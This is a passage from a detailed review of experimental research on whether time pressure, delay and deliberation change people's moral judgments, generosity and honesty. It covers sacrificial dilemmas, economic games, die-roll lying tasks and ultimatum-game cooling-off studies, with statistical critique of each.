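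The results also varied far more than chance would produce. About 81% of the total variation was between different results from the same study, and only 2% was between studies. In the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, for example, the same deadline raised acceptance of harm in one dilemma and apparently lowered it in another. The results of an experiment that uses only one or two dilemmas may therefore reflect those dilemmas more than any general difference between quick and slow judgment.

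### Objections to the null result

Greene and his colleagues recommend testing the model only with personal dilemmas, but many of the pooled studies included impersonal ones. Rehren therefore analysed the studies that used only personal dilemmas and found an even smaller average effect, 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13). The average was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) for personal dilemmas on which people disagree substantially, the type Greene and his colleagues consider most suitable.

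Another possibility is that the techniques failed to change how people thought. Rehren replies that studies with successful manipulation checks did not differ significantly from the rest, and that if the techniques had failed, the studies would be uninformative and still wouldn't support the model. This reply is sound, but the average effect in studies with successful checks was 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21), significantly above zero, which gives the model's defenders some support. However, most of these checks only compared response times, which are weak evidence that the techniques changed people's reasoning.

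Defenders of the model could also point to techniques that Rehren left out. People often accept more harm when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. Some researchers attribute this to greater deliberation, but Rehren cites several studies that attribute it to weaker emotion and greater psychological distance. He concedes that he did not search for experiments that changed people's mood, which might have altered the average. The two he knew of did not clearly support the model.

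The quality of the evidence is a more general worry. Many of the studies were small, few were preregistered, and nearly half of the results came without a manipulation check. Rehren answers that dismissing these studies for poor quality also means giving up much of the experimental support for the model. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to keep the favourable results, but weak studies still aren't good evidence that time has no effect.

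### Separating the two inclinations

An ordinary sacrificial dilemma offers only two answers, so anyone who accepts the harm counts as less deontological. But someone might accept it because she cares a great deal about the outcome or because harming people doesn't trouble her much. Conway and Gawronski proposed a method called process dissociation to distinguish these two motives. It adds dilemmas in which the harmful act also leads to the worse outcome, so that a rule against harm and a concern for consequences both favour rejecting it.

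The method estimates two quantities. *U* is the probability that a person's answer follows the outcome. *D* is the probability that, if it doesn't, the answer follows the rule against harm. People reject the harm in the added dilemmas if either influence is at work. In the ordinary ones, they reject it only if the outcome does not decide the answer and the rule does:

rejection when harm makes things worse = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

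rejection when harm saves more people = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*. Suppose people reject harm in 80% of the cases where it makes things worse and 50% of the cases where it saves more people. Then *U* is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and *D* is 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. The table adds three invented examples of how a deadline might change these people's answers.

| Effect of the deadline | Rejection when harm saves more | Rejection when harm makes things worse | *U* | *D* |
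|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Less attention to outcomes | 60% | 76% | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Stronger aversion to harm | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| A quarter of answers are guesses | 50% | 72.5% | 0.23 | 0.65 |

An experimenter who used only ordinary dilemmas would see the same rise, from 50% to 60%, whether people paid less attention to outcomes or became more averse to harm. The added dilemmas separate these explanations. But guessing also lowers *U*, so a drop in *U* under pressure doesn't by itself show that people gave less weight to consequences.

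Greene's model predicts that *U* falls when people can't deliberate. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes one experiment in which *U* fell while people memorized a string of digits. Rehren pooled 12 studies of this kind, with 2,577 participants, and found an average effect on *U* of 0.11 in the predicted direction, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23 (p = 0.079). This estimate is nearly twice the average for ordinary dilemmas but much less precise, so it doesn't clearly support the model, though a modest effect remains possible.

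Patil and colleagues, who defend the model, used process dissociation in several of their eight studies to compare people rather than experimental conditions. Among 4,204 participants, those who reasoned better or more readily were more inclined to give consequentialist answers but no less averse to causing harm. This suggests that better reasoners accept sacrifices because they give more weight to the outcome. The finding doesn't show that more time would change anyone's verdict, since someone who reasons well may give the same answer in 5 seconds as in 5 minutes.

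### Accepting harm and caring about consequences

Even a clear effect on sacrificial dilemmas would not show whether quick judgment makes people less concerned with consequences in general. *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (Capraro, Everett and Earp, 2019) separates two parts of consequentialist thinking. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt someone to help a greater number. Impartial beneficence is the view that people should promote everyone's good equally, including that of distant strangers, even if it requires great personal sacrifice. Sacrificial dilemmas don't measure impartial beneficence, which is arguably closer to the core of consequentialism.

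Earlier research by Kahane, Everett and colleagues found that the two attitudes are largely independent. People who endorse impartial beneficence tend to feel more concern for others, while those who endorse instrumental harm tend to feel less, and they score higher on measures of psychopathic traits. Accepting the harm in a dilemma may therefore reflect a weak aversion to hurting people more than a strong wish to do the most good.

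Capraro and colleagues tested both attitudes in three online studies with 970 people in total. They told some participants to rely on emotion or intuition and others to rely on reason, then asked them all to rate nine statements from 1 to 7. One of the statements about beneficence was that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life.

| Average agreement | Harm: intuition | Harm: reason | Beneficence: intuition | Beneficence: reason |
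|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (263 people) | 3.54 | 4.27 | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Study 2 (246 people) | 4.00 | 4.45 | 4.23 | 4.36 |
| Study 3 (461 people) | 3.82 | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.28 |

People told to use intuition agreed less with instrumental harm in all three studies, while their views on beneficence barely changed. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant in Studies 1 and 3 but not in Study 2 (p = 0.076).

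These studies used no time limit, so they don't show how hurrying would affect either attitude. The instructions also resemble those that produced unusually large effects in cooperation experiments, perhaps because participants responded as they thought the researchers wanted. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but note that other techniques had given similar results for sacrificial dilemmas. Rehren's later meta-analysis found no reliable effect for any of those techniques, which undermines that defence.

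Capraro and colleagues also question what hypothetical judgments can reveal. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets asked people to decide whether to give an electric shock to one rodent to spare five others. The shock was fake, but participants had reason to believe it was real. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they chose in the experiment.

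## First answers and second thoughts from the same person

Many time-pressure experiments on sacrificial dilemmas compare people who must answer quickly with others who have more time. This doesn't show how any one person's answer would have changed. Psychologists study that with the two-response method, in which the same person answers each question twice. Participants first answer under a short deadline while holding a visual pattern in memory. The deadline and the memory task are meant to prevent deliberation. Participants then see the question again and can take as long as they like to answer.

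### What a comparison of two groups leaves out

Suppose 100 people judge a dilemma in a hurry, and 50 of them accept the harm. After some thought, 10 of those 50 reject it, and 10 of the other 50 accept it. Half still accept the harm, although 20 people have changed their answers. An experiment that compared a hurried group with an unhurried one would find no effect of time.

If *a* is the share of people who switch to accepting the harm and *b* is the share who switch to rejecting it, comparing two groups estimates only *a* − *b*, while the share who change their answer is *a* + *b*. When *a* and *b* are both 10%, for example, the difference is zero even though 20% of people change their answer. If half of each group accepts the harm, the results are compatible with nobody changing, everybody changing or anything in between. The two-response method measures *a* and *b* separately.

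These shares matter for the classic dual-process model because it makes a claim about individuals. If people must override an intuition to reach a certain answer, most people who finally give that answer should have given the other one first.

### Consequentialist answers given at once

Bago and De Neys tested this claim on sacrificial dilemmas in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019). In the vast majority of cases where people ended with a consequentialist answer, they had already given it under the deadline and memory load. This counts against the part of Greene's model in which people must deliberate to accept the harm. A weaker form of the model could still be true, in which aversion to harm and concern for outcomes are different processes but neither starts earlier.

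The result also counts against a common argument for trusting consequentialist answers more than deontological ones, which is that they come from careful thought rather than a quick emotional reaction. This argument assumes that deliberate answers are correct by definition, which De Neys (2020) rejects in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*. If people often give consequentialist answers at once, the argument fails even if that assumption is true.

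### Selfish and prosocial choices

*Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) applied the method to economic games in seven experiments with about 750 people. In a typical round, participants saw a grid with four crosses for two seconds and had to memorize the pattern. They then had four seconds to make a choice in a dictator game, such as keeping 61 points and giving 39, or keeping 51 and giving 49. After picking out the pattern they had memorized, they saw the same game again and made a final choice with no time limit. Either choice could determine their payment, so they had a reason to take both seriously.

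The researchers based the deadlines on how long other people needed to read the problem and click an answer at random. Later experiments cut the limit to 2 or 3 seconds and made the pattern harder to remember. Four of the seven experiments also blocked the final choice for 10 seconds to give people time to reconsider.

The table combines the experiments on each game, and its percentages are calculated from the number of choices of each kind. A prosocial choice means giving the larger amount in the dictator game, contributing in the public goods game, or paying to punish an unfair offer by rejecting it in the ultimatum game.

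| Game | Selfish both times | Prosocial both times | Selfish, then prosocial | Prosocial, then selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 44% | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| Ultimatum | 40% | 45% | 8% | 6% |
| Public goods | 51% | 27% | 8% | 14% |
| All games | 45% | 38% | 9% | 8% |

Across all games, people changed 17% of their choices, but the share of selfish choices only fell from 53.9% to 53.2%. Of the final selfish choices, 85% matched the person's first choice, as did 81% of the final prosocial ones. If people usually had to deliberate to become generous, fewer than half of the final prosocial choices should have matched the first choice, and the same would apply to selfish choices if people usually had to deliberate to become selfish. Bago and colleagues conclude that generous and selfish people differ mainly in their intuitions, and that few people change their minds when they deliberate.

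This may explain why deadlines and enforced delays have such small effects in the pooled studies. A deadline can only affect people who would otherwise have changed their minds, and some of their changes cancel each other out.

The changes cancelled out less in the public goods game, where cooperative choices fell from 41% under the deadline to 35% afterwards. Bago and colleagues acknowledge that the social heuristics hypothesis predicts a change in this direction, but they argue that such changes are too rare for it to explain well how people decide. That is a fair objection to a theory about individuals, but a drop of 6 percentage points is larger than most pooled estimates of the average effect, so it would matter to anyone studying how hurrying affects a group. Careless mistakes probably don't explain the drop, because in control rounds where contributing paid best for everyone, people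 contributed 86% of the time both under the deadline and afterwards.

Findings for the ultimatum game show no such clear direction. In Capraro's pooled results, people encouraged to rely on intuition rejected more low offers. When the same people answered twice, Hungarian students rejected fewer unfair offers on reflection (58%, down from 62%), but an online sample under the stricter deadline rejected more (49%, up from 41%).

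### Whether the quick answer influences the later one

People may repeat their first answer to look consistent or to save effort. If so, the two-response method would underestimate how many would change their minds. To check this, Bago and colleagues had separate groups in three of the experiments answer only once, with no deadline or memory task.

| Selfish choices | Under the deadline | Final answer | Separate group answering once |
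|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 52.8% | 50.4% | 43.4% |
| Ultimatum game | 38.5% | 42.0% | 39.0% |
| Public goods game | 61.8% | 66.2% | 70.6% |

The single answers did not differ significantly from the final ones, and Bago and colleagues take this as evidence that the first answer has little influence on the final one. The check is weak, though, because the separate groups had only 58 to 82 people, who were recruited after the main experiments and not randomly assigned. In the dictator and public goods games, the single answers are further from the hurried answers than the final answers are, as they would be if giving a hurried answer first kept some people from changing it. The check also compares only averages, which would look the same if answering twice had stopped equal numbers of people from switching in each direction.

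The 17% could also be too high, because people sometimes give a different answer to the same question without having thought any more about it. To measure this, the researchers would have needed a group that answered twice under the same conditions. In the control rounds, self-interest and fairness favoured the same option, but people chose the other one about 13% of the time, which suggests some inconsistency.

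People may also have deliberated before giving their first answer. In the dictator game, they took 2.0 seconds on average under the 4-second limit and only 2.5 seconds with no deadline. But slower people changed their answers slightly more often than quicker people (18% of the time compared with 16%), when they should have changed them less often if they had already deliberated. Giving people longer to think made no obvious difference either. When Bago and colleagues repeated the game with the same deadline and a 10-second wait before the final choice, people changed 12% of their choices, compared with 18% without the wait.

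The researchers excluded rounds in which people missed the deadline or failed the memory task, about 12% of the total. This matters less than in experiments with two groups, because every remaining hurried answer is compared with the same person's later answer. However, people may have missed the deadline most often on the choices they found hardest, which are also the choices they would be most likely to change. In the stricter ultimatum game, the exclusions reached 27%. Including the rounds with memory errors barely changed the results, but the researchers could not do the same with late answers because they had not recorded them.

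### Whether people notice the conflict

Someone who quickly rejects harming one person to save five may not yet have considered the five lives. In the classic dual-process model, she would need to deliberate to take them into account. Alternatively, she may immediately sense both the objection to harming one person and the value of saving five, and find the objection stronger.

Białek and De Neys (2017) argue for this second possibility in *Dual processes and moral conflict*. They report evidence that people who give deontological answers are intuitively sensitive to the consequentialist side of a dilemma. Researchers can test for this by having people hold something in memory while they decide. If people still feel torn when they can hardly deliberate, deliberation can't be the only source of the conflict.

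In four experiments with economic games, Bago and colleagues had people rate how hard each decision was, from 0 to 100. People rated the hurried decisions they later changed about 9 points harder than the ones they kept. This fits the newer version of dual-process theory, in which deliberation matters mainly when competing intuitions are about equally strong.

But the ratings don't show that deliberation settled people's answers, because the same pattern would appear if people were unsure and answered twice. In the drift-diffusion model, someone who barely prefers one option will find the choice hard and will often choose differently the next time by chance.

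### People who change their answers a week later

Asking people the same moral question on different occasions can show how often they change their judgment without being told to reconsider. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, had 241 adults, nearly all British, judge six sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart. Participants rated whether the character should carry out the proposed act, from 1 ("definitely") to 7 ("definitely not"), with 4 as a neutral midpoint. The characters' names changed each time to make it less obvious that the dilemmas were the same.

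The table compares the answers from the first and second weeks. The correlation would be 1 if people's ratings kept exactly the same pattern and 0 if one week's ratings did not help predict the next week's. A reversal occurs when a person's rating crosses the midpoint, so that they now favour the opposite action.

| Proposed act | Correlation | Changed rating | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a shark from five swimmers to one | 0.62 | 55% | 17% |
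| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.58 | 56% | 20% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a railcar | 0.74 | 44% | 11% |
| Kill a patient to give his organs to five others | 0.66 | 28% | 6% |
| Kill a fellow hostage so that the rest can escape | 0.64 | 55% | 17% |
| Smother a crying baby to hide a group from soldiers | 0.74 | 52% | 11% |
| Average | 0.67 | 48% | 14% |

Almost half of the ratings changed within a week, and about one in seven crossed the midpoint. Judgments were slightly more stable between the second and third weeks, with an average correlation of 0.74 and 12% of judgments reversed. People were most consistent about the surgeon who kills a patient and least consistent about diverting the gas, so the amount of change depends heavily on the dilemma.

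Sacrificial dilemmas are hard by design, so they might produce unusually unstable answers. To check this, Rehren compared the stability of those answers with published results from two questionnaires about everyday moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Over about a month, average correlations between first and repeat answers ranged from 0.46 to 0.87 depending on the topic, and the correlation for dilemmas was near the middle of that range. In another study, 127 people answered one of the questionnaires three times over three and a half years. Depending on the topic, they reversed 13% to 20% of their judgments over the first two and a half years and 10% to 15% over the following year. These rates are close to those for dilemmas repeated after a week. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that much of the change is short-term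 fluctuation rather than a gradual shift in people's values.

People could also have changed their answers because they thought about the dilemmas during the week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for signs of this in the same data and found little. People who changed a rating between the first two weeks were more likely than others to change it again by the third, although someone who has found a good reason to change her mind should usually keep her new view. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness did not change their ratings more often. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one of them. They accounted for about 17% of the changed ratings, so they apparently changed ratings about as often as everyone else.

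None of these tests rules out reflection, since people may not remember what changed their minds. Some of the changes may also come from careless answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded anyone who failed an attention check, but they cannot separate carelessness from real instability. Both create the same practical problem for someone who has only one answer from each person. This has led researchers to repeat questions more often. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, for example, people answered the same kidney-allocation questions in ten sessions over two weeks.

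An experiment on reflection therefore needs a retest baseline, a group that answers twice without being encouraged to think in between. Suppose 18% of people reverse their judgment after a week in which they were told to reconsider it. If 14% of a baseline group reverse theirs, the instruction raised the rate by only 4 percentage points. Both groups must wait equally long, because people remember an answer from ten seconds ago much better than one from last week. The 14% from a one-week wait therefore can't be subtracted from the 17% in the economic games. Without a suitable baseline, we can't tell how many of those changes came from deliberation.

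## Lying under time pressure

Psychologists disagree about what people's first impulse is when a lie would earn them money. Some think it is to lie, and that people need time and self-control to resist, so a short deadline should produce more lies. Others think the truth comes to mind first and lying takes extra work, because the liar has to suppress the truth and make something up, so a short deadline should produce fewer lies. Experiments have found both effects, but the largest replications of the best-known experiment found no effect.

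### Private die rolls and messages to another player

In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die under a paper cup, looks at it through a small hole and reports the number, which determines her pay. Nobody else sees the die, so researchers can't tell whether any one report is a lie. They can only compare a group's reports with what fair dice would produce, an average of 3.5. If a share *p* of the group reports a six whatever they rolled and the rest are honest, the expected average is 3.5 + 2.5*p*. An average of 4.0 would then mean that one person in five was ready to lie.

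This privacy makes the task imprecise. Even if everyone were honest, the average report in a group of 36 people would vary by chance between about 2.9 and 4.1.

In the sender-receiver game, the experimenter can see each lie. For example, option A might pay the sender $2 and the receiver $1, while option B pays the sender $1 and the receiver $2. Only the sender knows the payoffs. She tells the receiver which option is better for him, and he then chooses one. If she names A, she has lied. The lie also costs another player money, whereas a false die report costs only the research budget. But the sender has to guess whether the receiver will believe her, and if she expects him to choose the other option, she may tell the truth to mislead him.

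### The 2012 experiments

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, gave students the die-roll task with either a short time limit or no limit. Students in the first experiment rolled three times but had to report only the first roll, while those in the second rolled once. Each analysis covered 72 people, after the researchers dropped four from the first experiment and two from the second for missing the deadline. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard deviations, assuming equal group sizes.

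| Experiment | Time limit | Average report with the limit | Average report without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rolls, report the first | 20 s | 4.56 | 3.87 | 0.69 (−0.04 to 1.42) |
| One roll | 8 s | 4.38 | 3.42 | 0.96 (0.17 to 1.75) |

The extra rolls gave students an excuse. Someone who rolls a two and then a five may feel that reporting the five is hardly a lie, since she did roll it. If everyone reported the highest of three rolls, the average would be 4.96. Students with no time limit lied somewhat when they had this excuse, but showed no sign of lying when they rolled only once. Students in a hurry lied in both experiments. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people automatically tend to lie for profit, and that time helps them hold back unless they can justify the lie to themselves.

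Nearly everyone in the study met the deadline, and the comparison group had no enforced delay, so any difference between the groups comes from hurrying. To check that hurried students could remember their roll, Shalvi and colleagues ran a separate test, in which 25 of 26 people remembered theirs.

The weakness of the experiments is their small sample size. With 72 participants, they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 points or more on the die, and both results were smaller than that. Shalvi and colleagues' rank tests gave p-values of about 0.04 and 0.03, only just below the usual threshold.

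### A dispute about the first impulse

Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013), in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, objected that people can decide what to report before they even roll, and cited many studies in which lying took more mental effort than telling the truth. In their own experiment, 28 people each reported 12 rolls of an eight-sided die (honest average 4.5), half of them immediately and half after shaking the cup again. In the first six rolls, people claimed higher numbers after the extra shake, and only these delayed reports were above the honest average (p = 0.031). After a short break, the difference disappeared. Foerster and colleagues concluded that spontaneous reports are quite honest and that lying takes time.

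In *Honesty requires time*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2013) replied that nobody had set or measured how long these participants took. The extra shake also produced another number, which might have interrupted their thinking or drawn their attention to the higher numbers they could claim. Most of the studies of mental effort had told people when to lie, so the participants had no temptation to resist. Shalvi and colleagues limited their own claim to tempting, private situations in which the lie is easy to make up.

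These are fair points, but two others are weaker. Shalvi and colleagues counted the break as a replication of their result because people showed signs of lying only before it. But average reports before and after the break did not differ significantly, and people had also had practice by the time they reported after it. Shalvi and colleagues also argued that students who chose a number before rolling would have lied equally with and without a deadline. But a student who knows she will have only a few seconds may choose in advance for that reason.

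### Two larger replications

In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues (2020) report two preregistered replications of the one-roll experiment, along with a reanalysis that found the 2012 evidence weak. In the first replication, with 428 people, the correlation between time pressure and the reported number was only 0.05. Because the researchers had tested people in large groups, unlike in the original, they ran a second replication with 297 people in small groups and found a correlation of 0.03. The original result was about 0.27 on the same scale.

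Van der Cruyssen and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the first replication, the results were about 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than under the rival hypothesis. In the second, they were about 10 times more likely. The researchers concluded that the original study may have overestimated both the size of the effect and how widely it applies.

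With samples of this size, a true difference of more than about half a point on the die is unlikely. That rules out an effect as large as the original one but not a moderate effect, because a half-point difference would result if one person in five switched from honesty to always claiming a six. The University of Amsterdam announced the replications under the headline *Most people remain decent even when under pressure* (2020), but the replications only compared hurried people with unhurried ones. Finding no difference between the groups doesn't show that most people in either group were honest.

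### Deception games

In Capraro's 2017 deception-game experiments, people sent fewer deceptive messages under time pressure, which supported the opposite view. Capraro, Schulz and Rand reported a result in the same direction in 2019. Barak and Bereby-Meyer, in an unpublished study of deception and trust, found more lying under pressure. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues, includes all of these studies. It also includes two time-pressure experiments in which lying harmed no particular person, one by Lohse and colleagues and one by Barcelo and Capraro. The table uses the meta-analysis's counts of liars, which are estimates for tasks where individual lies could not be observed.

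| Experiment | Who lost by a lie | Lied under pressure | Lied in comparison group | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capraro 2017, pilot | Another person | 42% | 56% | −14 (−24 to −4) |
| Capraro 2017, main | Another person | 43% | 56% | −13 (−19 to −6) |
| Capraro, Schulz and Rand, first | Another person | 33% | 39% | −6 (−13 to 2) |
| Capraro, Schulz and Rand, second | Another person | 31% | 38% | −7 (−15 to 0) |
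| Barak and Bereby-Meyer | Another person | 88% | 76% | 12 (0 to 24) |
| Lohse and colleagues | Nobody in particular | 23% | 35% | −12 (−23 to −2) |
| Barcelo and Capraro | Nobody in particular | 15% | 15% | −1 (−6 to 5) |

The 2017 result is the clearest, with about 1,000 people in the main experiment. The two 2019 experiments suggest an effect about half as large, which is clearly different from zero only when the two are taken together. All four come from overlapping teams using similar games, so they show that time pressure can make people more honest in that setting, but not how general the effect is.

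### Lies with and without a victim

Köbis and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results by looking at who the lies harmed. The team included Shalvi, Bereby-Meyer and Verschuere, who had worked on the failed replications. They pooled 73 studies with 12,711 people and separated lies that hurt an identifiable person, such as another player, from lies that hurt only something abstract, such as the research budget.

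Promoting intuition raised the odds of lying by 46% when the victim was abstract. If 20% of people would otherwise lie, about 27% would lie with intuition promoted. Promoting intuition made no detectable difference when the victim was identifiable. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people feel both an impulse to take the money and an impulse to avoid hurting others, and that these cancel out when a lie has a clear victim.

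The difference between the two kinds of victim is uncertain. It narrowly missed statistical significance for the number of liars (p = 0.052) and narrowly reached it for the size of their lies (p = 0.047). Only five studies in the analysis of size had an identifiable victim. Publication bias may have distorted both estimates. In *The truth about lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost all measures of dishonest behaviour.

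The distinction predates Köbis and colleagues' analysis. The social heuristics hypothesis suggests it, and Pitesa and colleagues tested it in 2013 in small experiments on people with depleted self-control. However, Köbis and colleagues don't say whether they had settled on the distinction before analysing the 44 studies from their first search, and the preregistrations they cite are for later searches. Their analysis may therefore not have tested the distinction independently.

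The case is weaker still for time pressure alone. Only 14 of the studies used it, while 30 used depletion, and the main article gives no separate estimate for the 14. If the distinction held under time pressure, people in a hurry should lie more when nobody in particular loses. In the table, they lied less in one such experiment and about equally often in the other. They lied more in the 2012 die-roll experiments, but both were small, and the two larger replications did not reproduce the one-roll result. The results with identifiable victims mostly favour honesty under time pressure, except in the unpublished study.

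Köbis and colleagues' strongest evidence for the distinction has the same problem. When they kept only the seven most precise studies, promoting intuition made people lie more when the victim was abstract and less when the victim was identifiable. But all four studies with an identifiable victim, by Capraro and by Capraro, Schulz and Rand, used time pressure in a deception game. Of the three with an abstract victim, the one with the largest effect compared people using their native language with people using a foreign one, and Barcelo and Capraro's time-pressure experiment showed no effect. The apparent reversal could therefore be due to the technique or the task rather than the victim.

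### A test that changed only the victim

In *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving everyone the same die-roll task and varying who would lose from a lie. In their preregistered experiment, 764 people in China rolled three virtual dice on their phones and reported the first roll, either within 13 seconds or at their own pace. Some were told that a higher report would leave less of a fixed bonus for another participant, who did not actually exist. The software recorded the rolls, so the researchers could identify each lie. It never produced a six on the first roll, so everyone could gain by lying.

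| People who lied | 13-second limit | Own pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lie costs another participant money | 31% | 29% |
| Lie costs nobody in particular | 23% | 20% |

Time pressure had no detectable effect with either kind of victim. People lied somewhat more when another participant would lose money (p = 0.045), the opposite of what one would expect if an identifiable victim discouraged lying. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a bonus may have felt like a competition, in which trying to win seems acceptable.

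The experiment is a weak test of time pressure, because people under pressure took 10.4 seconds on average and the others took only 14.1. Those under pressure reported feeling only slightly more pressed for time than the others did. About a third of the 1,151 people recruited are missing from the analysis, mostly because they did not finish or their data were incomplete. If the deadline caused more losses in one group, the groups may no longer be comparable. Some participants may also have suspected that the software was recording their rolls.

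Even so, the results narrow the range of plausible effects. Cheng and colleagues compared how pressure changed the odds of lying with each kind of victim. The ratio of the two effects was 0.92 (0.48 to 1.78), where 1 means that pressure had the same effect with both. The average effects across all of Köbis and colleagues' studies imply a ratio of about 0.66, which is within this interval. The full reversal in their seven most precise studies implies a ratio of about 0.42, which is outside it.

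A deadline can therefore make people more honest in one task and have no clear effect in another. One possible reason is that some lies harm an identifiable person. Another is that the experimenter can see a lie in the deception game but not in the original die-roll task, and Shalvi and colleagues suggested in 2012 that fear of detection might make hurried people more honest. A third possible reason is that a sender in the deception game has to predict how someone else will respond to her message, which takes time that a hurried person may not have. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary independently whether the lie harms an identifiable person, whether it is private and whether the liar has to predict another player's response, with a deadline short enough to change how long people think.

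## Delays of minutes, hours or a day

Most of the experiments described so far made people wait 10 to 35 seconds, which may be too little time to calm down or rethink a hard question. A few researchers have tested longer waits, from 30 seconds to several weeks. People who receive an unfair offer of money seem more willing to accept it after ten minutes or a day, although estimates of the increase range from a few percentage points to more than 50. In a different game, a 30-second pause made people more willing to punish.

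A wait could change someone's answer because her anger fades, because she thinks of new reasons, or because she forgets details of the case. Anger should fade even if she spends the time on something unrelated, but reasoning requires her to keep thinking about the decision. Forgetting should matter little if the experimenter shows her the case again before she answers. In Suter and Hertwig's dilemma experiment, students who spent a three-minute wait on a distracting task answered much like those who spent it deliberating, a hint that any effect of the wait may not depend on continued reasoning.

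### Ten minutes between the offer and the answer

The ultimatum game suits research on anger because responders have to give up money to punish a low offer. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students in Maastricht play it once in pairs for €10. Everyone also filled in a questionnaire. In one condition, responders answered the offer immediately and did the questionnaire afterwards. In the other, they did the questionnaire after seeing the offer and answered about ten minutes later.

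Without the delay, nobody accepted an offer of €1 and 16% accepted €2. After the delay, 66% accepted €1 and 75% accepted €2. The difference was not significant for higher offers. At the post-delay rates, a proposer who offered €1 could expect to earn about €6, more than the €5 from an even split.

The experiment was too small to show how large the effect is. Each condition had 42 responders, and only some of them received a low offer. The difference for offers of €2 was 59 percentage points but barely significant (p = 0.048), which suggests that only about a dozen people across the two conditions received that offer. The evidence that the delay had some effect is stronger, because the difference for all offers of €2 or less was clearly significant (p = 0.0008).

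Grimm and Mengel used three questionnaires. One asked neutral questions, such as favourite colour, another resembled an intelligence test, and the third asked for opinions about social justice. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between them. If responders had needed to think the offer over, the intelligence questions should have interfered, so this result slightly favours fading anger over reasoning as the explanation. But there were few low offers, and dividing them among three questionnaires left little chance of detecting a difference. Everyone also had to wait for the slowest person to finish, which gave the others some time to think.

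### A day to reconsider

*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) tested a much longer wait with 1,250 people online. Each proposer could split €10 evenly with a responder or offer €2 and keep €8. Responders first gave an answer without knowing that they could change it. They then learned that they would receive an email 24 hours later with a link to make a final decision, and that the proposer would see only the final decision.

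Some pairs played for cash and others for tickets, worth €1 each on average, in a lottery with six €500 prizes. Oechssler and colleagues used the lottery to make the stakes feel higher without spending more. The table shows how people responded to the unfair offer.

| Payment | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours | Switched to accepting | Switched to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash (94 people) | 43% | 39% | 9 people | 6 people |
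| Lottery tickets (112 people) | 28% | 21% | 11 people | 3 people |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that a cooling-off period works when people see the stakes as high. They base this on a significant drop in rejections with lottery tickets and no significant drop with cash. But the drops, 7 points with lottery tickets and 3 with cash, are too close to distinguish in samples of this size. The drop with lottery tickets was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.029), which checks only for a change in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the same counts gives p = 0.057.

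With both groups combined, rejections fell from 34% to 29%, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 0 to 10 points. Of all participants, 14% changed their answer. A similar share of people reversed their judgment of a sacrificial dilemma when asked again a week later without any encouragement to reconsider, so much of the change may be ordinary inconsistency. But inconsistency alone should produce about equal numbers of switches in each direction, and 20 people switched to accepting while 9 switched to rejecting.

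Surprisingly, a ten-minute wait in Maastricht had a much larger effect than a day's wait online. The stakes don't explain the difference, because the Maastricht students also played for a few euros in cash. The experiments differ most in their rejection rates without a delay, when 84% of the Maastricht students rejected €2, compared with 43% of the online cash group. After the wait, the rates were 25% and 39%. Oechssler and colleagues say their online group's initial rate is in line with earlier findings, so the initial Maastricht rate may have been unusually high by chance, which would exaggerate the effect of the delay.

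The design of the online experiment could also have hidden part of an effect, because responders had already given an answer and some may have been reluctant to contradict it. Oechssler and colleagues therefore regard their estimate as a lower bound. About 7% of those with an unfair offer never returned to make a final decision, and the analysis counted their first answer as final.

Many of the first answers also took time. Among people who did poorly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the median time to reject the unfair offer was 56 seconds with cash and 114 seconds with lottery tickets. These times include reading the rules, but some people may have started to calm down before giving their first answer.

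### Whether anger fades

After the final decision, Oechssler and colleagues asked responders what they had felt while making it. Those who had received an unfair offer reported more anger and envy than those offered an even split, so a day had not removed these feelings completely. Responders did not rate their feelings on the first day, so it is unclear whether the anger had weakened.

The reasons people gave for switching sound more like reasoning than fading anger. Of the 11 people who first rejected the lottery tickets and later accepted them, 9 wrote, in effect, that two tickets were better than none. One responder wrote that they had first wanted to get back at the proposer, and had then changed their mind through reason. But the advantage of two tickets over none was just as obvious on the first day. Anger may have kept people from acting on that argument until they calmed down, in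 which case both explanations would be partly right. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the final screen repeated the offer and what each player would receive.

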